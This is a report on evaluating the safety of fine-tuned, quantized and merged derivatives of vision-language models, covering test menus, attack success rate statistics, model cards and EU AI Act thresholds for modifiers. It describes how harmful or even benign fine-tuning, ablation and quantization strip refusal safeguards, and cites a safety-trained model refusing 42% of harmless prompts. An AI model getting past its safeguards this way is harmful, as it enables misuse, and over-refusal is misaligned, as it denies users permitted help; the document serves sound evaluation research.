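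This is a good argument against claiming that W(θ) covers every derivative, but a much smaller test would still be useful. Developers could agree on a fixed menu of common benign changes, for example:

- LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary questions about documents;
- full fine-tuning on the same questions;
- fine-tuning on questions with one-word answers;
- retraining the vision connector with the backbone frozen;
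- 4-bit quantization by a named method;
- averaging the weights with those of a named relative.

Running each of the four kinds of training three times would take 12 training runs and produce 14 derivatives. Including the original, the developer would have 15 models to score. Testing them on 1,680 prompts each would produce 25,200 answers to judge, which is well within the means of a company that can train a vision-language model.

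Some evidence suggests that a small set of tests could be informative. In Che and colleagues' experiment on hazardous knowledge, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so a few well-chosen attacks could have stood in for many of the others. It is not yet known whether the same is true of benign changes to vision-language models.

The developer should publish the result for every item, because the maximum alone might come from a change the hospital would never make. If developers began training their models specifically to pass, an outside tester could keep one of the datasets secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its attack.

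### When enough training undoes any safeguard

If the cost limit c is too high, every model may fail the test, which then can't help a buyer choose between them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, W(θ) will be high for every model once c is large enough and M includes harmful fine-tuning. TamperBench's results are already close to this, with all 21 models above 0.74.

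A more informative result would be the cost of failure. The tester sets a threshold for the ASR, say 30%, and reports the lowest cost at which a derivative reaches it:

F(θ) = the lowest cost(T) for which S(T(θ)) ≥ 30%

As before, only modifications in M that leave the model capable count. The tester could measure effort in training examples, steps, computing time or money. These units don't always give the same ranking, so the tester has to name the one used in the report. As with W(θ), a more thorough search can only make the result worse. F(θ) is therefore the least effort that the testers found, and someone else may find a way that takes less.

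In TamperBench, a defence called Booster showed a benefit only against a weaker form of harmful fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After this attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without Booster and 0.07 with it. After the full-strength attack, the version with Booster scored at least 0.82, so the defence appeared useless. The team had tuned Booster's settings against the weaker attack, which probably made its result look better, but they searched for a new attack on the defended model before reporting the score.

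Still, a safeguard that takes many training steps to remove may do little to stop somebody who wants to remove it. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI's approach may be more useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because it tests what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

The amount of fine-tuning it takes to make a model fail matters more when the failure is accidental. If a model's attack success rate (ASR) passes 30% after one round of training on 1,000 ordinary invoices, many users will reach that rate unintentionally. If the ASR stays near its original value after 50,000 invoices, the archive has some reason to expect its own fine-tuning to do little harm, though it should still run the test.

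### Changes that have nothing to do with safety

A derivative's score can change even if its willingness to help with harmful requests does not. A derivative that has lost competence can look safer, as models in MM-SafetyBench did when they misread the pictures. TamperBench found the same effect in text. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and convincing. For a vision-language model, testers could check competence with harmless pictures of the same kind, for instance by asking the derivative to describe the harmless half of DUAL-Bench's written instructions.

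A derivative may also lose the ability to answer in full sentences. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that standard safety tests may not work on a model fine-tuned to give answers such as "yes" or "no". Suppose the hospital trains a model to look at an X-ray and reply only "fracture" or "no fracture". If the model gives one of these replies to every harmful prompt, its ASR is 0%, even though it hasn't learned to refuse anything.

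The paper recommends measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model and can help identify incoherent output. Perplexity might not reveal the problem with the X-ray model, whose short replies are good English. The paper also suggests rewriting the safety test in the format the model learned, which suits that case better. The tester could ask the model whether it should help with a request and let it answer "yes" or "no", though this would measure whether the model recognizes harm, not what it would do.

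Capability tests can be misleading in similar ways. TAR scored low on MMLU-Pro partly because 22% of its answers lacked the letter the test required. When a language model graded the answers by meaning, the score rose from 18% to 24%. TAR still did worse than the other models, but the automatic scoring exaggerated the gap.

String matching can count a reworded refusal as a failure, so the same judge should score the original model and the derivative by the meaning of their answers. A person should also check a sample from each model, because the judge may make more mistakes with the derivative's style. A second judge would help too, because whether a model seems more or less safe after benign fine-tuning can depend on the evaluator as well as the test.

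The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each question, often changes along with the weights, and adding a single sentence to it can change the ASR a lot, as with MM-SafetyBench's safety prompt. The tester should also run the original model with the derivative's prompt to separate the two effects. Suppose the original has an ASR of 10% with the developer's prompt and 13% with the hospital's, while the derivative has 15% with the hospital's. Three points of the increase come from the prompt and two from the new weights. The hospital needs the 15% figure because it describes the system the hospital will use, while a researcher studying fine-tuning needs the two-point increase caused by the new weights.

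If the derivative's training data include safety examples, some may overlap with the test or, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, have been produced in much the same way as the test examples. Lee, Shu and Xiong avoided direct overlap when they trained models to refuse harmful combinations of pictures and text. They built 1,400 training examples from a separate collection of photographs and kept SIUO for testing. Both sets still concern the same kind of harm, so a good result on SIUO doesn't show that the model also improved on other kinds, such as written instructions inside a picture.

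Their results also show why harmless prompts belong in the test:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safe answers on SIUO | Refused harmless VLGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Trained with Pragma-VL, a more elaborate method | 61.1% | 42.3% |

On SIUO, the two safety-trained versions differ by about 8 points. On harmless prompts, their refusal rates differ by 35 points, and one version refuses four out of ten, which few people would want. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, so differences in wording may explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it.

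### Comparing the same questions before and after

Once these errors are under control, the tester can compare the two models question by question. Take a hypothetical derivative and its original, both tested on MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions with one type of picture. The original gives unsafe answers to 168 questions and the derivative to 252:

| Hypothetical result | Derivative safe | Derivative unsafe | Total |
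|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe | 1,412 | 100 | 1,512 |
| Original unsafe | 16 | 152 | 168 |
| Total | 1,428 | 252 | 1,680 |

The derivative has 100 new failures. It also refuses 16 requests that the original answered unsafely. The ASR rises from 10% to 15%, which is

(100 − 16) / 1,680 = 5 percentage points

Comparing only the two totals would give the same 5-point increase but would not show the 16 improvements. With the full comparison, a tester can read the answers to the 116 questions whose verdict changed and check whether the derivative really became more or less willing to help. If 84 of the 100 new failures turned out to be refusals phrased in unfamiliar words, the whole increase would disappear.

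A paired comparison also reduces random error. Some questions are harder than others, and when both models answer the same ones, much of that variation cancels out. If b is the number of new failures, r the number of new refusals and n the number of questions, the standard error of the rise is

√(b + r − (b − r)² / n) / n

In the example, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way. The rise is therefore between about 3.8 and 6.2 points, if the questions are a fair sample of the requests that matter.

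The margin grows quickly as the test shrinks. MM-SafetyBench's tiny version has 168 questions and its illegal activity scenario has 97. The next table keeps the same proportions as the example and changes only the number of questions:

| Questions | Margin for a single ASR of 10% | Margin for the rise, separate sets of questions | Margin for the rise, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | ±6.0 points | ±9.3 points | ±5.1 points |
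| 168 | ±4.5 points | ±7.1 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,680 | ±1.4 points | ±2.2 points | ±1.2 points |

With 97 questions, a tester would expect about six new failures and one new refusal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 168, the paired comparison barely detects the increase in failures, and the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. The margins of error for the two smaller tests are rough because so few answers change. Showing each question with three types of picture doesn't triple the evidence, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others.

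These margins cover only the choice of questions, not the randomness of training, which may be larger. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup. If three training runs on the same data gave ASRs of 11%, 15% and 19%, the middle run's margin of ±1.2 points would badly understate how much the next run could differ. The menu therefore needs to include repeated runs, with every result published.

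Picking the highest of many measured scores tends to overstate the true score. Suppose ten derivatives all have a true ASR of 10%. If their random errors are independent, the highest measured score will average about 11.1% with 1,680 questions and 13.6% with 168. TamperBench is open to this error because its developers used the StrongREJECT score both to choose the most harmful version and to report its harmfulness. The effect is surely small compared with the changes they found, but it could matter a good deal for benign changes of a few points. The tester can avoid it by using half of the questions to find the worst derivative and the other half to score it.

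## Who tests a derivative after release

The hospital could test its X-ray adapter itself, or hope that the original developer, the hosting platform or a regulator has tested something similar. Developers mostly leave testing to the hospital, and EU rules on general-purpose models rarely require anyone to do it.

### What cards and licences ask for

NVIDIA warns that fine-tuned models need additional testing. In the Nemotron 3 Nano Omni card, it recommends the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, and calls tests of both the parts and the whole system "essential" before deployment. For the hospital, the model with its adapter would be a part, and the software that radiologists use would be the system. The advice doesn't cover which safety suites to run or what score would be good enough.

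Google DeepMind asks for less. In the Gemma 4 model card, it encourages developers to "exercise caution and implement appropriate content safety safeguards" suited to their product, and to monitor continuously during fine-tuning, but only for bias. A hospital could follow all of this by adding a guard model and checking answers for prejudice against patients, without ever testing how its fine-tuned model responds to harmful requests.

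Gemma 4's licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't require testing either. People who pass on modified files must say that they changed them, but they don't have to report what the changes did. Earlier Gemma models had a stricter licence. According to Laufer and colleagues, anyone who passed on a derivative had to include a copy of the agreement, which prohibited uses such as sexual chatbots.

If a licence required testing, derivatives might not keep that requirement for long. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 derivatives with their parents and found that 15% had a different licence. Uploaders most often replaced the old Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict use, even though the change may have violated the original terms. Uploaders who drop a ban on sexual chatbots would probably also drop a requirement to run VLGuard.

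### What derivatives' own cards contain

Laufer and colleagues report that models with a recorded parent or child almost always have a model card, so the third of their collection without cards consists mostly of models with no known relatives. But derivatives' cards tend to contain little information. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

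Those words appear only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, which suggests that common training software writes them. The software can fill in what it recorded during training, such as the learning rate, but not an ASR unless somebody has run a safety suite.

Laufer and colleagues' figures on the length and wording of model cards are only indirect evidence. They don't show how many fine-tuned vision-language models come with safety results, because a card of any length can include or omit a safety score. A researcher could find out by searching the cards of a few popular models' derivatives for the names of safety suites and reading the matches by hand. Reading them would matter because an uploader may have copied the parent's card along with its scores, in which case the card would present the parent's score, S(θ), as the derivative's, S(T(θ)).

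The gap widens when people modify an already modified model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models with at least two rounds of derivation. For these models, even an accurate model card from the original developer describes weights two or more steps removed from the ones people are running.

### Why a platform can't easily test everything

Hugging Face hosts most of these models, which makes it a plausible place to test them. Casper and colleagues see a need for evaluation on this scale but say it is far off. Platforms already struggle to reliably identify and remove models that violate their content policies. Running a safety suite is harder to automate than enforcing those policies, because models differ in architecture and new ones arrive constantly.

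Casper and colleagues estimate that potentially thousands of models are uploaded each day. If a platform gave MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions, each with one picture, to 1,000 new models a day, it would have to judge 1.68 million answers daily, and that would test the models only as uploaded. If it also applied the changes listed in the previous section, it would have 15 versions of each model to score, requiring 12,000 training runs and producing 25.2 million answers a day.

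Most uploads aren't vision-language models, and many have hardly any users, so it seems feasible for a platform to start by testing the most downloaded derivatives of a few popular models. But the platform would also need to know each derivative's parent, since an ASR of 20% could be a great improvement or a serious loss of safety, depending on the parent's ASR.

Uploaders sometimes name the wrong base model. Aharon and colleagues, for example, found an adapter offered for the wrong version of Llama. Researchers have therefore developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing ancestry across a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also mostly assume that each model has a single parent, so they don't handle merged models. They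 have trouble with distilled models too, which may have a different architecture from the models they imitate.

Developers could instead mark their weights with a hidden signature, called a watermark. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which are the changes a tester would want to trace.

Even perfect records on Hugging Face would not include private derivatives. A hospital that trains an adapter on its patients' X-rays, for example, has no reason to upload it.

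Independent researchers can also test public models, though some face legal risks. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research. Some even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of such research.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the organisations that develop such models and put them on the European market under their own name. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The main condition in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

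The European Commission uses training compute as a practical measure of such a change, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Modifiers often don't know that figure. The law firm Freshfields explains that if they can't estimate it either, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable ones.

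Suppose the hospital trains a LoRA adapter for the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 30.7 billion parameters. It uses 5,000 X-rays, each of which takes up 1,120 tokens, the highest setting Gemma 4 offers for an image. The question and report add another 880. If the training goes through the data three times, the model processes

5,000 × 2,000 × 3 = 30 million tokens

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

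6 × 30.7 billion × 30 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is somewhat too high for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, but the difference hardly matters here:

| Limit for modifiers | Compute | Multiple of the hospital's run |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, April 2025 | about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 540 |
| Final guidelines, original compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 6,000 |
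| The same, for a model with systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 600,000 |

The hospital would need about 30 million X-rays to reach even the 3.3 × 10²² threshold. According to the FAQ, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The Commission intended this because it didn't want to burden everyone who builds on an existing model.

The draft limit in the table comes from a law firm's summary, Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The change in the limit between the draft and the final version made no difference to users like the hospital, but it matters for larger projects. For example, training the same Gemma model on 20 billion tokens would take about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is above the draft limit but well below the final ones.

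The threshold doesn't seem to have changed since. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists no change to the rule for modifiers in its summary. It dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but the Commission published them on 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably an error rather than a sign of a new edition.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

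### What the EU rules leave untested

A modifier that crosses the threshold wouldn't necessarily have to run a safety suite. For most models, the new provider's documentation only has to cover its changes and the training data it added. But the modifier of a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for that class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. These include evaluating the model and testing it with adversarial prompts.

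The original developer keeps its own duties. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that the original developer and the company that fine-tunes its model may both need to comply. If the original model has systemic risk, its developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk while the model is in use. Following the EU's Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. A regulator could argue that the developer should test fine-tuned versions because fine-tuning an open model is foreseeable, but the Commission's FAQ doesn't mention such tests.

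A different rule covers versions that the developer makes itself. In the text of the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run, including changes made after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), adds that the compute threshold never applies to the original provider. The Commission would therefore treat NVIDIA's two quantized versions of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as the same model as the original, although each of the three sets of weights could have a different ASR.

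Compute is a reasonable rough measure of whether a modification has created a more capable model, but a poor measure of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Skin-Deep* used only 25 harmless examples to make seven language models comply with nearly all harmful requests. Ablation and quantization can take far less compute than the original training, regardless of their effect on refusals.

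The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may matter more to the hospital. They cover some medical devices and could well cover a tool that reads X-rays. According to Mondaq, the rules for AI used as a safety component in such products will apply from August 2028. The rules concern the finished product, so they could require testing no matter how little compute the adapter took.

### The modifier's test and the developer's

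The best argument for leaving testing to modifiers is that they know what the model is for. The hospital has the adapter, the system prompt and a good idea of what its staff will ask, while Google DeepMind has none of these. Laufer and colleagues found that 23% of the derivatives they compared had a different task label from their parent, so the original developer often couldn't have chosen suitable test prompts.

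Testing is also a small job for the hospital compared with collecting 5,000 X-rays with reports. The hospital would give the same 1,680 questions to the original model and the derivative, then judge the 3,360 answers.

But the hospital needs someone who can choose a test suite, set up a judge and recognise a false alarm. It also has to run its own tests on the original model, as does every other careful user, because Google DeepMind reports only "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4 and gives no attack success rate (ASR). The pretrained version of the largest Gemma 4 model had about 803,000 downloads in one month, according to Google DeepMind's page for it. Many of those will be repeat downloads by the same people, but even a few hundred organisations fine-tuning the model would repeat many tests that Google DeepMind could run once.

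The developer can also act on a bad result before release. If fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless documents doubles the attack success rate, Google DeepMind could try a different kind of safety training and test again. The hospital can only repair or abandon its own adapter, while everyone else keeps using the original weights.

Developers may object, correctly, that their test results wouldn't carry over to someone else's data. A hospital that read "robust to benign fine-tuning" in a model card might wrongly skip its own test. Casper and colleagues also say that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

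On balance, the developer has the stronger duty to test changes that many users will make, and the modifier has to test the version it will run. The developer could make the modifier's job much easier by publishing the original model's answer to every question, along with the judge and all the settings. The hospital would then generate 1,680 answers instead of 3,360, and could see which requests its adapter had taught the model to answer.
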